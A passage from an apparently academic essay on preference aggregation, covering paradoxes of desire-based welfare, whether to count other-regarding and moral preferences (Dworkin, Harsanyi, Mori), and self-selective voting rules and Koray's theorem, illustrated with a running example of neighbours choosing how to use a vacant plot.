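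Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, find that a theory of what makes lives go well has a similar lack of grounding. Harsanyi and others hoped to compare people's well-being by asking what people would prefer if they could choose, for example, between being Makena eating meat and being Laurence eating fish. But people disagree about such choices. Olga would rather have the life of an academic and Neil that of a banker, and more information might not change their minds.

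To make them agree, the theory could require fully informed and rational people to prefer one life to another exactly when it is better. But on the same theory, a life is better because such people prefer it. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then counting people as rational only if their mathematical beliefs are true.

Greaves and Lederman don't think this theory is inconsistent. It can even select a particular ranking, by considering the possible world most like ours in which everyone's ideal preferences agree. Oddly, this means Robert's ideal preferences might have been different if Sarah had never existed, even if he doesn't care about her. Their main objection is that the theory was supposed to explain what makes a life better, and it no longer does. The same objection would apply if an aggregator used some outside rule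 to choose a ranking for a street of pure altruists, because the neighbours' concern for one another wouldn't explain why that ranking was chosen.

### Wanting one's own life to go badly

A single person's preferences can conflict like Ada's and Ben's. According to desire-satisfaction theories of welfare, people's lives go better when they get what they want and worse when they don't, in proportion to how much they want it. In *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, Bradley (2007) imagines Epimenides, who has only two desires. He wants an apple, with intensity 5, and doesn't get one. He also wants his life to go badly, with intensity 10.

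If Epimenides's life is going badly, he has what he wants, so his welfare is 10 − 5 = 5 and his life is going well. If it isn't going badly, his welfare is −5 − 10 = −15, so it is going badly. Fred Feldman had pointed out this "paradox of desire" in 2004. The paradox matters for aggregation because a rule that adds up people's welfare needs a number for Epimenides, and the theory gives no consistent one.

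Chris Heathwood replied, in a passage that Bradley quotes, that everyone faces this problem because it arises without any theory of welfare. If someone wants, with intensity 10, to have more frustration than satisfaction overall, and has 6 units of frustration from other desires, the same contradiction follows. Heathwood concluded that any solution to this more basic paradox will also solve the problem for desire-satisfaction theories.

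One solution is to say that nobody can have such a desire. Skow explains how this might work on an account where desiring something means being disposed to bring about the situations in which it is true. If a desire's own existence makes it impossible to separate those situations from the others, then nobody has that desire, even if they believe they do.

Bradley thinks this is still a problem for the desire theorist. Wanting one's desires frustrated may be paradoxical for everyone, but wanting one's life to go badly seems coherent until we assume that welfare consists in getting what one wants. Skow adds the case of a person who wants to be badly off, with intensity 10, but is eating peanuts that they want with intensity 20. Their welfare is 10, and there is no contradiction. As they eat, their desire for peanuts weakens, and once it drops below 10 the contradiction appears. The theorist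 then has to say that the person has suddenly stopped wanting to be badly off, although the person notices no change. The theory leads to the same contradiction if A wants B to be well off, B wants A to be badly off, and they want nothing else. It is hard to believe that two people couldn't have these desires.

Another idea is to disregard desires about one's life as a whole. Bradley shows that this wouldn't be enough by describing a person who lives for only two days. On Tuesday their only desire is that Wednesday not go well, and on Wednesday their only desire is that Tuesday went well. Neither desire is about their whole life, but together they have the same structure as Ada's and Ben's wishes.

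We could also sort preferences into levels, as Zinke does in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*. Preferences about the world are on the first level, and every preference about preferences is on a higher level than the ones it concerns. Zinke notes that a preference about itself, such as the preference that nobody interfere with this very preference, doesn't fit on any level. Ada's and Ben's wishes don't fit either, since each would have to be above the other.

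An aggregator could avoid the paradoxes by counting only first-level preferences, those that aren't about other preferences. Bradley rejects this for theories of welfare, because a smoker who wants to lose the desire to smoke seems better off when it goes away. A more lenient aggregator could count every preference that can be assigned a level. This would include the smoker's preference, but it would exclude friends' preferences about each other's overall happiness, even if the friends have enough tastes of their own for their utilities to have a unique solution.

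### Satisfaction by degrees

Skow would rather let people want to be badly off, and revises the theory so that desires can be partly satisfied. The scale runs from −1 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction, so its midpoint is 0 where Ada's and Ben's was one half. We can apply this to Epimenides. Suppose welfare can range from −40 to 40, and his desire to be badly off goes steadily from fully satisfied at −40 to fully frustrated at 40. His welfare w must then satisfy

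w = −5 − 10w/40,

which gives w = −4. His desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree 0.1, which adds 1 to the −5 from the missing apple. His life is going slightly badly, and he gets a little satisfaction from that.

The relationship doesn't have to be a straight line. As long as the degree of satisfaction changes continuously with welfare, there is a consistent answer. At very low welfare, Epimenides's desires add up to more than his welfare, and at very high welfare they add up to less. Somewhere in between, the two must be equal. (This is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.)

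Skow must still deny that anyone can have a "sharp cut-off" desire to be badly off, one that is completely satisfied whenever their welfare is below zero and not satisfied at all otherwise. Some people might insist that they have this desire, but Skow doubts that people can discover by reflection how the satisfaction of their desires varies. For anyone who rejects partial satisfaction altogether, Skow suggests keeping desires all-or-nothing but letting people's welfare also depend on how close they are to getting what they want.

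A bigger drawback for an aggregator is that the answer depends on a curve nobody knows how to draw. If Epimenides's desire goes from fully satisfied to fully frustrated between −1 and 1 instead of between −40 and 40, his welfare is about −0.45 instead of −4. Skow doesn't offer a general theory of these curves, and admits that what someone wants no longer settles how satisfied they are. A runner who wanted to finish a marathon in three hours and took 3:01 has presumably got most of what they wanted, but it isn't clear how much.

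Degrees of satisfaction also don't help much when more than one welfare level is consistent. Suppose someone's only desire, with intensity 10, is to be well off. In the original theory, their welfare could consistently be 10 or −10, just as the truth-teller could consistently be true or false. If satisfaction rises steadily as welfare goes from −40 to 40, the only consistent level is 0. But if it rises steadily from −5 to 5, with the desire fully frustrated below that range and fully satisfied above it, then −10, 0 and 10 are all consistent. Skow leaves open what to say about this person, but points out that anyone who judges outcomes by people's welfare will need a definite number.

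*A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* (Davies, 2023) considers theories that base welfare on people's coherent judgements about what is good for them, rather than on their desires. These theories avoid the original paradox, because you cannot coherently judge that it is good for you that your life is going badly for you.

But Davies describes another paradox that they don't avoid. Pythagoras distrusts the number ten, and judges that it would be good for him if fewer than ten of his judgements about his own good were satisfied. Exactly nine of his other judgements are satisfied. If this one is satisfied too, the total is ten, so it isn't satisfied. If it isn't, the total is nine, so it is. Davies doesn't think we can dismiss the judgement as incoherent, since it would have caused no trouble if only eight others had been satisfied. Pythagoras has been unlucky, like someone who wants two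 cakes but can afford only one.

Skow's method could give an answer here if Pythagoras's satisfaction fell steadily as the total rose from nine to ten. But "fewer than ten" sounds like a sharp cut-off, and it is harder to explain away than the cut-off in the desire to be badly off, because people often care about exact numbers but few have precise views about where their welfare crosses zero.

### Adding up preferences as a policy

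On Dai's other reading, preference utilitarianism is advice about how to get what one already wants, so it would be compatible with any values, including complete selfishness. Although following the sum of everyone's preferences usually means giving up some of what one wants, Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that it can be worthwhile.

The argument starts with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate each choose whether to cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or to defect, which earns the defector $5. Each cares only about their own bank balance. Defecting pays $5 more whatever the others do, but each player gets only $5 if everyone defects and $38 if everyone cooperates.

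Hofstadter tells the players that he chose them because they think alike about problems like this. Oesterheld argues that they should then cooperate, because each player's choice is evidence about what the others will choose. A player who accepts this reasoning should cooperate if doing so raises the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5 out of 19, or about 13 percentage points per person. Someone who counts only what their choice causes would still defect, so the argument depends on a disputed view of rational choice.

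Oesterheld extends this to a universe, or collection of universes, large enough to contain many distant agents who reason as we do but have different goals. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and there is little left to reduce where you live. You could produce a gain of 1 by your own standards, or a gain of 100 by the standards of distant agents who value art or science. Elsewhere, an art lover who can do little more for art may be deciding whether to reduce suffering instead. If you both reason alike, your decision to help with art is evidence that the art lover will help with suffering.

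Oesterheld concludes that all such agents should "effectively adopt" the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights that give everyone equal gains from the compromise. Unlike the narrator's deal with Alice, this compromise doesn't require the agents you help to help you in return. You might help someone who can do nothing for you, because doing so is evidence that other agents, whom you can't help, will help you.

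This removes the circle that worried Dai, because nobody's goals change. The person who cares about suffering still cares only about suffering, and supports art as a way to reduce it. The inputs to the sum are the utility functions people had before hearing the argument, so the sum never becomes one of its own inputs.

However, the argument needs people to have some goals that aren't just about other people's goals. In Hofstadter's game, the payoffs are amounts of money, which don't depend on what the players think of one another. If each player's only goal were for the other nineteen to achieve their goals, the game would have no payoffs, and it wouldn't matter how similarly the players reasoned. Treating the sum as a policy means a moral theory no longer has to turn people into pure altruists, but it doesn't determine what people want if they are already pure altruists.

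## Should preferences about other people, including the aggregator's moral ones, be counted?

In every circle so far, somebody's preferences depended on what other people wanted or on the combined ranking. An aggregator could avoid all these circles by counting only what people want for themselves. The third Dana, who wants only what is best for the street, would then have no preferences to submit, and Ben's fondness for her would not be counted.

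This excludes more than it has to, since a wish for the street's children to have a playground, whatever the children themselves want, isn't circular. People who would still leave that wish out would do so mainly because counting it would give some people more influence or benefits than others.

### Counting the same benefit twice

Suppose an altruist and an egoist are to divide an income of 13. Each gets utility u from their own income, yA for the altruist and yE for the egoist. The egoist cares about nothing else, but the altruist also cares half as much about the egoist's utility. Their total utilities are then

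altruist: u(yA) + ½u(yE), egoist: u(yE),

which add up to u(yA) + 1½u(yE). The egoist's income counts one and a half times because somebody cares about it, and the altruist's counts only once. If u is the square root of income, the sum is highest when the altruist gets 4 and the egoist gets 9. If we leave out the altruist's concern, each gets 6.5.

Counting the altruist's concern leaves them worse off by their own total utility, which is 3.5 under the unequal division and about 3.8 under the equal one.

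Mori traces this objection to a 1993 paper by the economist Paul Milgrom, who argued that welfare analysis should exclude concern for others because including it counts the same consumption twice. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, cites a similar argument by Yew-Kwang Ng, who calls the problem "multiple counting" because many people may care about the same person.

Counting a benefit more than once changes the result only if some people receive more concern than others. If Ada cares half as much about Ben's private utility as about her own, Ben cares half as much about Cleo's, and Cleo half as much about Ada's, then everyone's private utility counts one and a half times and the ranking stays the same. Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, similarly finds that when the population grows at a constant rate, each generation's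 concern for its children and its parents' concern for it cancel out, so policymakers can ignore both. Among people living on the same street, though, concern is rarely spread so evenly.

### Laundering preferences

The case for leaving out preferences about others is stronger when people wish one another harm. Chang describes an example by Bernard Williams, in which most citizens are so prejudiced against a small minority that even knowing it exists distresses them. If we count the majority's distress, the sum of utilities may favour removing the minority.

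Hare defended utilitarianism by arguing that no actual Nazis had a desire to be rid of Jews that was intense enough to outweigh the suffering it caused. Chang replies that the desires don't have to be intense if enough people have them. If each victim loses 1,000 units of utility and each persecutor gains 1, the persecution raises total utility once there are more than 1,000 persecutors per victim. Giving hostile preferences a hundredth of their normal weight would only raise the threshold to 100,000 persecutors per victim. To rule out persecution at every ratio, we have to give hostile preferences no weight.

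The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of exclusion "laundering preferences". Harsanyi wanted to exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another. He thought people with hostile feelings still belong to the moral community, but that preferences arising from those feelings shouldn't be counted.

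Harsanyi originally counted altruistic preferences, even though most people care more about their family and friends than about strangers. He later accepted a broader exclusion that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had proposed in the 1970s. Dworkin distinguished a personal preference, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from an external preference, about the goods or opportunities that others receive. A white applicant to a segregated law school might support segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. External preferences also include affectionate ones, such as wanting one's friends to do well.

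### Sarah's admirers and the Nazi

Dworkin's main argument for excluding external preferences is that counting them contradicts the reason for adding up preferences at all. He gives its final form in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, where he asks whether a majority's disapproval can justify a ban. He starts from the idea that utilitarianism is attractive because it treats people as equals, weighing preferences only by their intensity, regardless of who holds them. A constitution that gave double weight to the preferences of one citizen, Sarah, would lose this attraction.

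Now suppose the constitution is neutral, but many people love Sarah and want her preferences to count double. Say she wants a concert hall with strength 4, and others want a library with a combined strength of 6. Sarah's admirers don't care about music, but their disappointment if she loses has a combined strength of 3. If we count that disappointment, the hall wins by 7 to 6. Doubling Sarah's weight would also have made the hall win, by 8 to 6, so the neutral constitution has produced the result we rejected as unfair.

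A utilitarian can reply that counting the fact that people hold a view doesn't require accepting the view as true. Sarah's admirers are disappointed, and a utilitarian can count that disappointment even though they are wrong about what she deserves.

Dworkin answers with the example of a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Utilitarians can be neutral between people who like poetry and people who like push-pin, a simple children's game, because utilitarianism implies nothing about which of them should get what they want. But they can't be neutral about the Nazi's preference, since their theory implies that it is unjust. If they count it, they have a duty to defeat the Nazi's view and also a duty to satisfy his preference as energetically as any other. Dworkin thinks the same is true of the admirers' preference, although it is more cheerful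 and may come from affection instead of political theory.

Dworkin also mentions in a footnote that counting such preferences has "obvious dangers of a circle". For example, Sarah's admirers might want whatever would win if her preferences were counted double. If that calculation includes their own preferences, they need its result before they can say what they want.

### Does counting a preference endorse it?

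Chang agrees that utilitarians should exclude external preferences but doubts that counting them is a contradiction. A utilitarian can deny that a rival theory is true, try to talk people out of it, and still think it right to count their preferences as long as they hold it. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) adds that even if the Nazi's preference won, the justification would be utilitarian. This would undermine the Nazi's own claim, which is about the theory's truth rather than its popularity.

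An election official can likewise count votes for a party that wants to abolish elections without agreeing with it. Dworkin accepts a version of this point. He says a "thin" theory could give everyone's political preferences equal weight in choosing a constitution without contradiction, because it would cover only how to choose one. He objects to utilitarians who think the sum of preferences determines what justice requires.

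Even for that utilitarian, counting the preference does not by itself create a contradiction. The duty to defeat the Nazi's theory can be a duty to argue against it, and the duty to count the preference can apply until the argument succeeds. The position is still awkward, as Chang points out, because the utilitarian becomes partly a political pollster who may have to sacrifice some people's personal interests to satisfy a theory the utilitarian considers false. This is a good reason to exclude such preferences, but it rests on a view about equality and not on logic alone.

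The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought equality required counting the admirers' preferences about Sarah. In his view, counting them doesn't count anyone's preferences twice, and discarding them would count the admirers for less than other people. Dworkin replied that this would be true of votes, because someone who votes for Sarah's success has used up their vote. But adding one preference to the sum takes nothing away from a person's others, so the admirers' wishes for themselves count in full whether or not their wishes for Sarah are counted.

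Dworkin's reply works for a plain sum but not if we first rescale everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the altruist's and the egoist's private utilities each range from 0 to 1. The altruist's total then runs from 0 to 1.5, so we divide it by 1.5, which leaves two thirds of a unit for the altruist's own income and one third for the egoist's. Caring about the egoist takes up a third of the altruist's influence, much as Hart feared. If we discard that third without rescaling again, the altruist counts for less than the egoist. An aggregator who wants to exclude external preferences should therefore do so before rescaling.

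### The aggregator's own moral views

The Nazi's preference conflicts with the aggregation rule, but the third Dana prefers whatever the rule recommends. Counting her preference doesn't commit anyone to defeating it, so Dworkin's charge of contradiction doesn't apply to her. He would still exclude her preference because he excludes every political preference, including ones he agrees with.

Dworkin gave his reason in answering another of Hart's objections. Hart suggested that the support of liberals with no personal stake had been decisive when England repealed its laws against homosexual relationships in 1967, and asked how counting their preferences could have wronged anyone. Dworkin replied that those liberals had argued that the laws were unjust, and hadn't offered their own desire for reform as a reason for it. He added that the case for reform would have been just as strong if hardly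 any heterosexuals had supported it.

On this view, Dana's moral opinions belong in the argument about what the street should do, but her wanting people to follow them isn't a further reason to follow them. Chang quotes the political philosopher Brian Barry, who thought it would be "rather eccentric" for a utilitarian to count other people's judgments about social welfare when forming their own. It would be stranger still for Dana to count her own judgment when forming that same judgment.

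If Dana wants only what the rule recommends, she loses little by being left out. In a weighted sum her weight would have cancelled anyway, and in a majority vote excluding her removes only the extra solutions that her ballot created. But if she believes that the residents owe the street's children a playground, excluding that belief could change the result.

Excluding Dana's moral preferences also doesn't make the procedure morally neutral. Someone has to decide which preferences to launder, and if she designs the rule, her moral views will influence that decision instead of appearing as a row in the table.

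### What follows from respecting people's own choices

Mori reaches a similar exclusion without appealing to the motives behind people's preferences. An outcome in Mori's model specifies what happens to each person, and society and its members all handle risk consistently, as in Harsanyi's theorem. There are two further assumptions:

- **Mutual independence.** If two gambles give Ada the same chances for herself, and the same chances for everyone else taken together, she is indifferent between them. She may care about other people, but not about whether her good luck coincides with theirs.
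- **Individual sovereignty.** If two gambles give everyone except Ada the same chances, taken together, society ranks those gambles as she does. The same holds for every other person.

The first assumption is what allows Mori to split each person's utility into a self-regarding and an other-regarding part. With both assumptions, society's utility must be

W(x) = a₁s₁(x₁) + a₂s₂(x₂) + … + aₙsₙ(xₙ),

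where xᵢ is what happens to person i, sᵢ is that person's self-regarding utility, and every weight a is positive. Other-regarding preferences can affect the weights but nothing else. The rich voter who supports higher taxes on the rich therefore counts as someone who would lose money.

To see why, suppose we change only what happens to Ada. Society's preferences must follow hers, so social utility must rise in proportion to her self-regarding utility. The rate could still depend on how Ben is doing, if helping Ada counted for more when Ben is badly off.

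A pair of coin tosses like those in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem shows that the value of helping Ada can't depend on how well off Ben is. Ada and Ben have the same chances in both tosses, but in the first they win or lose together, and in the second one wins and the other loses. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so society must be too. If helping Ada were worth more when Ben is badly off, society would prefer the second toss. Ada's utility must therefore add to society's at a constant rate, and since the same is true for everyone, society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

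The theorem gives people who already accept sovereignty a reason to exclude other-regarding preferences. As Mori says, those who want these preferences to count for more can instead treat the theorem as an argument against sovereignty. Many policies violate sovereignty, including compulsory seatbelts and pension contributions.

### Letting concern for others set the weights

Mori also proposes a way to choose the weights, using how much people care about one another. It requires everyone to care at least slightly about everyone else and to respect the other person's tastes about their own life. Society's weight on each person is then the geometric mean of the weights that all n people give that person, meaning the nth root of their product. In an example from Mori's paper, with our neighbours' names added, this gives:

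| | Weight on Ada | Weight on Ben | Weight on Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's preferences | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's preferences | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Cleo's preferences | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Society | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Mori proves that for three or more people of this kind, only the geometric mean meets three conditions. If everyone has the same preferences, society must share them. Society's preferences must not depend on who holds which preferences. And when a decision affects only some people, society must consider only preferences about those people. Rescaling everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1 fails the last condition, because Ada's influence on a choice between Ben and Cleo would depend on how much she cares about people the choice doesn't affect.

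An aggregator can adopt these weights as its own, and they will still be well defined. Suppose Dana joins the three neighbours and wants to weigh people as the rule does. If b is her weight on Ben relative to Ada, then b = (1 × 1 × 1/8 × b)^(1/4), and the only positive solution is 1/2. Ben had the same weight without her, so including her doesn't change the geometric mean, just as it didn't change the average.

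The drawback is that external preferences regain much of their influence. If nine people in a group of ten each double their weight on Sarah, her weight in the result rises by a factor of about 1.87. Mori acknowledges that the result would reflect people's prejudices about race, gender and class, and would favour anyone with a large family or many friends. An aggregator who accepts Dworkin's argument could keep the first theorem but would need another source for the weights.

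### Keeping the Pareto principle

Mori's rule can also reject a change that everyone wants. Suppose a change lowers Ada's self-regarding utility by 17 and raises Ben's and Cleo's by 16 each. With the weights in the table, Ada's total utility rises by 15, because she cares as much about each of the others as about herself. Ben's and Cleo's totals each rise by 1. But society's utility changes by −17 + 8 + 8 = −1, so the rule rejects the change.

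This violates the Pareto principle that society should prefer whatever everyone prefers. Mori accepts the violation, noting that many people find the principle less compelling when preferences concern others. Ada's support for the change shows that she is generous, but it doesn't show that her own life would go better.

Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, keep the Pareto principle and reach nearly the opposite result. In their model, as Mori describes it, each person's utility is the sum of a self-regarding part, about their own consumption, and an other-regarding part, about consumption across society. If social welfare increases with each person's utility, the other-regarding parts almost entirely determine it. For instance, how much people dislike income inequality among strangers tightly limits how much society may dislike inequality. If people are paternalistic about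 one another's choices, society must be paternalistic too.

A simple sum suggests how this can happen. Suppose that in a society of a million, each person gives weight 1 to their own tastes about their own life, and a thousandth of that to their opinion about how each other person should live. Ada's tastes then have weight 1 in decisions about her life, but other people's opinions have a combined weight of about 1,000. If they all think she should save more for retirement, the sum will favour making her do so. (This example assumes that people's concern for each stranger doesn't shrink as the population grows.)

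The two results show that keeping sovereignty nearly eliminates other-regarding preferences, while keeping the Pareto principle nearly eliminates self-regarding ones. Amartya Sen found a related conflict in 1970, when he showed that protecting even a few personal choices, such as what to read, can lead to outcomes that everyone would prefer to avoid.

Circularity doesn't help us choose between them, since neither model includes preferences about other people's preferences. The choice depends more on what the combined ranking is for. If it is meant to measure how well people's lives are going, Ada's generosity shouldn't make her loss look like a gain. If it is meant to express what people want their society to do, leaving out their views about society is harder to justify. Manski (2025) takes the second approach, arguing that economists should include people's actual preferences about distribution,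 such as a preference for equity, instead of assuming that people are self-centred.

### Gandhi and Bundy

In the online discussion of Alice and the narrator, one participant objected to excluding preferences about other people by comparing Gandhi with the serial killer Ted Bundy. The participant assumed, for the sake of argument, that Bundy's preferences were purely selfish. People already complain that preference utilitarians give the two men equal weight. If we count only self-regarding preferences, we count all of Bundy's but leave out the ones we most admire in Gandhi.

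Another participant replied that Gandhi would still be better off this way. Suppose he cares as much about Bundy's interests as about his own. Then the sum of the two men's self-regarding utilities equals Gandhi's total utility, so maximising that sum gives Gandhi what he wants. Counting his concern for Bundy would give Bundy's interests double weight, more than Gandhi himself gives them.

The first two options in this table illustrate the reply.

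| | Gandhi's self-regarding utility | Bundy's self-regarding utility | Sum of these | Gandhi's total utility | Sum of total utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Option 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Option 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 13 | 15 |

If only the first two options are available, the aggregator chooses Option 1, which Gandhi prefers, when it leaves out his concern for Bundy, and Option 2 when it counts that concern.

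The reply fails if Gandhi wants something for Bundy that Bundy doesn't want. In Option 3, Bundy achieves spiritual salvation, which is worth 6 to Gandhi and nothing to Bundy. Gandhi likes this option best, and it wins if we count everyone's total utility. If we count only self-regarding preferences, Option 1 wins, and Gandhi gets 9 instead of 13. The same problem arises if he wants something that benefits nobody whose utility is counted, such as the survival of a forest that none of them will visit.

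The reply can also fail if Gandhi cares more about Bundy than about himself. Suppose they divide an income of 170, each man's private utility is the square root of his income, and Gandhi gives Bundy's utility three times the weight of his own. Leaving out Gandhi's concern for Bundy gives each man 85, which is worth 36.9 to Gandhi. Counting it gives Gandhi 10 and Bundy 160, which is worth 41.1 to Gandhi, almost the most he could get from any division. So the reply protects moderate altruists from losing out because of their generosity, but it doesn't help someone who wants to give nearly everything away.

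### When the two kinds of preference can't be separated

Excluding any preferences about other people also requires the aggregator to distinguish them from personal preferences. Chang notes that Dworkin's definition of a personal preference depends on what counts as a good. If the satisfaction of seeing others suffer is a good, a sadist's preference is personal. Chang suggests that Dworkin must have had a narrower definition in mind, perhaps one limited to a person's own physical or sensory experiences.

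A narrow definition can exclude moral preferences that people have about their own lives, which creates problems. Dworkin would exclude an ascetic's preference for consuming less so that others can have more, because it depends on a political or moral theory. Chang objects that a planner following this rule would see the ascetic's frugality as a distortion, and would have a reason to make the ascetic consume more and to discourage environmentalists from recycling, since the satisfaction they get from it wouldn't count. Chang would therefore count moral preferences about how to live one's own life and exclude only those about how others should live.

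Even this line can be hard to draw. Dworkin considers people who object to pornographic advertising in public places. Some may dislike seeing it, others resent what their neighbours enjoy, and many feel both. Someone's hopes for their own attitudes to sex, or for their children's, are partly moral opinions. Dworkin doubts that more information would help, because our words for motives aren't precise enough to separate these feelings. He suggests allowing restrictions based on such mixed preferences only if they do no serious damage to the people they restrict.

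Mori's more formal approach has a similar difficulty. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo must each live in a different one of three houses, and Ada's utility is 2 if she gets the first, 1 if she gets the second and 0 if she gets the third. This could mean that she likes the first house best, but it could equally mean that she likes the third best for herself and cares even more about where the others live. We can't tell which, because she can't change houses unless somebody else does too. A fourth, empty house would solve the problem, because she could then move without affecting anyone else.

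In the three-house case, no two outcomes differ only in what happens to one person, so sovereignty never applies and society can rank the outcomes in any way. The vacant plot is similar if a garden, a playground and a car park each change the street for everybody. Ben's utility of 1 for the car park might mean that he wants to park there, or that he thinks Ada should have somewhere to park. We can't tell which from his ranking of the three options. Dana could ask him, but she would have to trust his answer, and he may not know his own motives.

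## Can a group choose its voting rule by using that rule?

So far Dana, or whoever designed the procedure, has picked the aggregation rule. The residents might want to pick it themselves, since who gets their way often depends on the rule. But they need a rule to make that choice, and if they use their current one, they are using it to choose between itself and the alternatives.

To vote on rules, the residents need preferences about rules. The simplest assumption is that they care only about which option a rule picks. If everyone knows how everyone else ranks the options, each person can work out what every rule would pick. Someone who prefers the garden to the playground then prefers any rule that picks the garden to any rule that picks the playground, and is indifferent between rules that pick the same option. Koray (2000), in *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite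 theorems*, uses these induced preferences to test rules for consistency. A rule is self-selective if it picks itself when people use it to choose among rules.

### A rule that rejects itself

Suppose three residents rank the garden first, the playground second and the car park third, and two others rank the playground first, the car park second and the garden third. Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins. With three options, the Borda count gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second.

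| | Garden | Playground | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Borda points | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The garden wins under plurality, and the playground wins under the Borda count. Suppose the residents use the Borda count to choose between these two rules. The three who prefer the garden rank plurality first, and the other two rank the Borda count first. With only two candidates, each first place is worth one point, so plurality wins 3–2 and the Borda count does not select itself.

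The Borda count can even lose to a dictatorship when a group uses it to choose between the two. In an example from Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, two people rank five options a-b-c-d-e and a third ranks them e-b-c-d-a. The Borda count picks b, with 9 points to 8 for a. The dictatorship always picks the first person's favourite, which is a. Two of the three people prefer a to b, so they rank the dictatorship first and it wins the Borda vote.

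Passing the test in a particular case isn't much of a recommendation, though. Koray and Slinko also describe nineteen people with these rankings:

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a-c-b-d |
| 4 | b-a-c-d |
| 5 | c-a-b-d |
| 6 | d-b-a-c |

Plurality picks d. A runoff between the two options with the most first places picks c, which beats d by 13–6. The Borda count picks a. Option b beats every rival head-to-head, so any Condorcet rule picks b. Each of the four rules picks a different option, so voters rank the rules as they rank the options, and each rule chooses itself.

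### Koray's theorem

Koray proved that with three or more options, a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is a dictatorship. The theorem covers rules that return a single winner from any number of options. A rule is neutral if it treats the options alike, so that swapping two names on every ballot swaps them in the result, and unanimous if it picks any option that everybody ranks first. It is universally self-selective if it picks itself whatever people's rankings are and whatever finite set of rules it competes with. When people are indifferent between some of the rules, they may list those rules in any order, and the rule must pick itself for at least one combination of orders.

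A dictatorship passes easily, because the dictator likes no rule better than one that picks the dictator's favourite option. The example of the five residents shows why other rules fail. The playground wins under the Borda count, but the garden would win 3–2 if the car park were removed. The Borda count selected the other rule over itself for the same reason, since the residents ranked the two rules exactly as they ranked the garden and the playground.

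This argument works for any neutral rule. Suppose a rule picks the garden from three options, and we use it to choose between itself and a rule that picks the playground. It can pick itself only if it would also pick the garden over the playground when those are the only two options. So under a universally self-selective rule, removing a losing option never changes the winner.

The rule's choices between pairs of options therefore can't form a cycle. Suppose it picked the garden over the playground, the playground over the car park and the car park over the garden. The option it picked from all three would have to beat both others, but each option loses to one of the others. So the choices between pairs form a ranking, which meets the conditions of Arrow's theorem, and there is a dictator.

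Koray and Slinko prove that there is a dictator by shrinking a powerful group. Suppose some group always gets its way on a pair of options when its members agree and everyone else wants the opposite. Suppose also that the group is split into two parts. The first part ranks the options garden, playground, car park, the second ranks them playground, car park, garden, and everyone outside the group ranks them car park, garden, playground. The whole group prefers the playground to the car park, so the playground comes out above the car park. If the playground also comes out above the garden, the second part has got its way against everyone else. If it doesn't, the garden is above the playground and therefore above the car park, which only the first part wanted. In both cases a smaller group has the same power, and repeating the argument leaves one person. A few more steps show that this person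 gets their way whatever the others want.

If we drop the unanimity requirement, one other kind of rule passes, the kind that always picks a particular person's least favourite option. That person likes this rule least, so it picks itself.

### Limiting the rivals

Universal self-selectivity is a severe test because a rule must choose itself even over rules that no society would consider using. Koray and Slinko therefore add a constitution that excludes some rules in advance. Their main example admits only rules that always pick a Pareto optimal option. With at least three voters, a neutral rule that passes this easier test is either a dictatorship or what they call a Pareto anti-dictatorship, which picks the Pareto optimal option that one particular person likes least.

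All five residents prefer the playground to the car park, so the car park isn't Pareto optimal. If one of the garden's supporters is the anti-dictator, the playground wins. Koray and Slinko point out that this rule takes account of everybody's opinion and gives nobody an unfair advantage. But it puts the anti-dictator at a disadvantage and gives them a reason to lie, because they would get the garden by claiming to like the playground best.

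Other restrictions help even less. Koray and Unel (2003), in *Characterization of self-selective social choice functions on the tops-only domain*, considered only rules that always pick somebody's first choice, and the impossibility remained. A group could also list a few familiar rules and use the one that picks itself, but more than one might do so, as in the example with nineteen voters. Houy, in *A note on the impossibility of a set of constitutions*, proves that no set of different neutral rules always leaves a group with exactly one stable choice.

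### Choosing a rule for choosing a rule

Even if the residents agree to vote on whether to use the Borda count or plurality, they need a rule for that vote, and then a rule for choosing that rule. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem in a 1962 book on constitutions but mostly avoided it by concentrating on unanimous consent.

Sometimes the regress ends by itself. When the five residents vote on whether to use plurality or the Borda count, both rules pick plurality, because both amount to majority voting when there are only two candidates. The residents therefore get the garden whichever rule they use for that vote, and they have no reason to go up another level.

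With three rules, the result can depend on how people order the rules they are indifferent between. Suppose the residents add anti-plurality, under which the option with the fewest last places wins. It picks the playground, as the Borda count does. If everyone ranks the Borda count above anti-plurality, the ballots on rules have the same pattern as the ballots on the plot, with plurality in place of the garden, the Borda count in place of the playground and anti-plurality in place of the car park. Plurality picks itself, and the other two rules pick the Borda count. The same disagreement then reappears at the next level and can continue at every level after that.

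But suppose the two people who want the playground list anti-plurality first. Plurality now has 6 Borda points, the Borda count 5 and anti-plurality 4, so the Borda count picks plurality too. Only anti-plurality still leads to the playground, so one level further up, the three people who want the garden put it last. If everyone also lists plurality above the Borda count, all three rules pick plurality, and the garden wins whichever rule the residents use.

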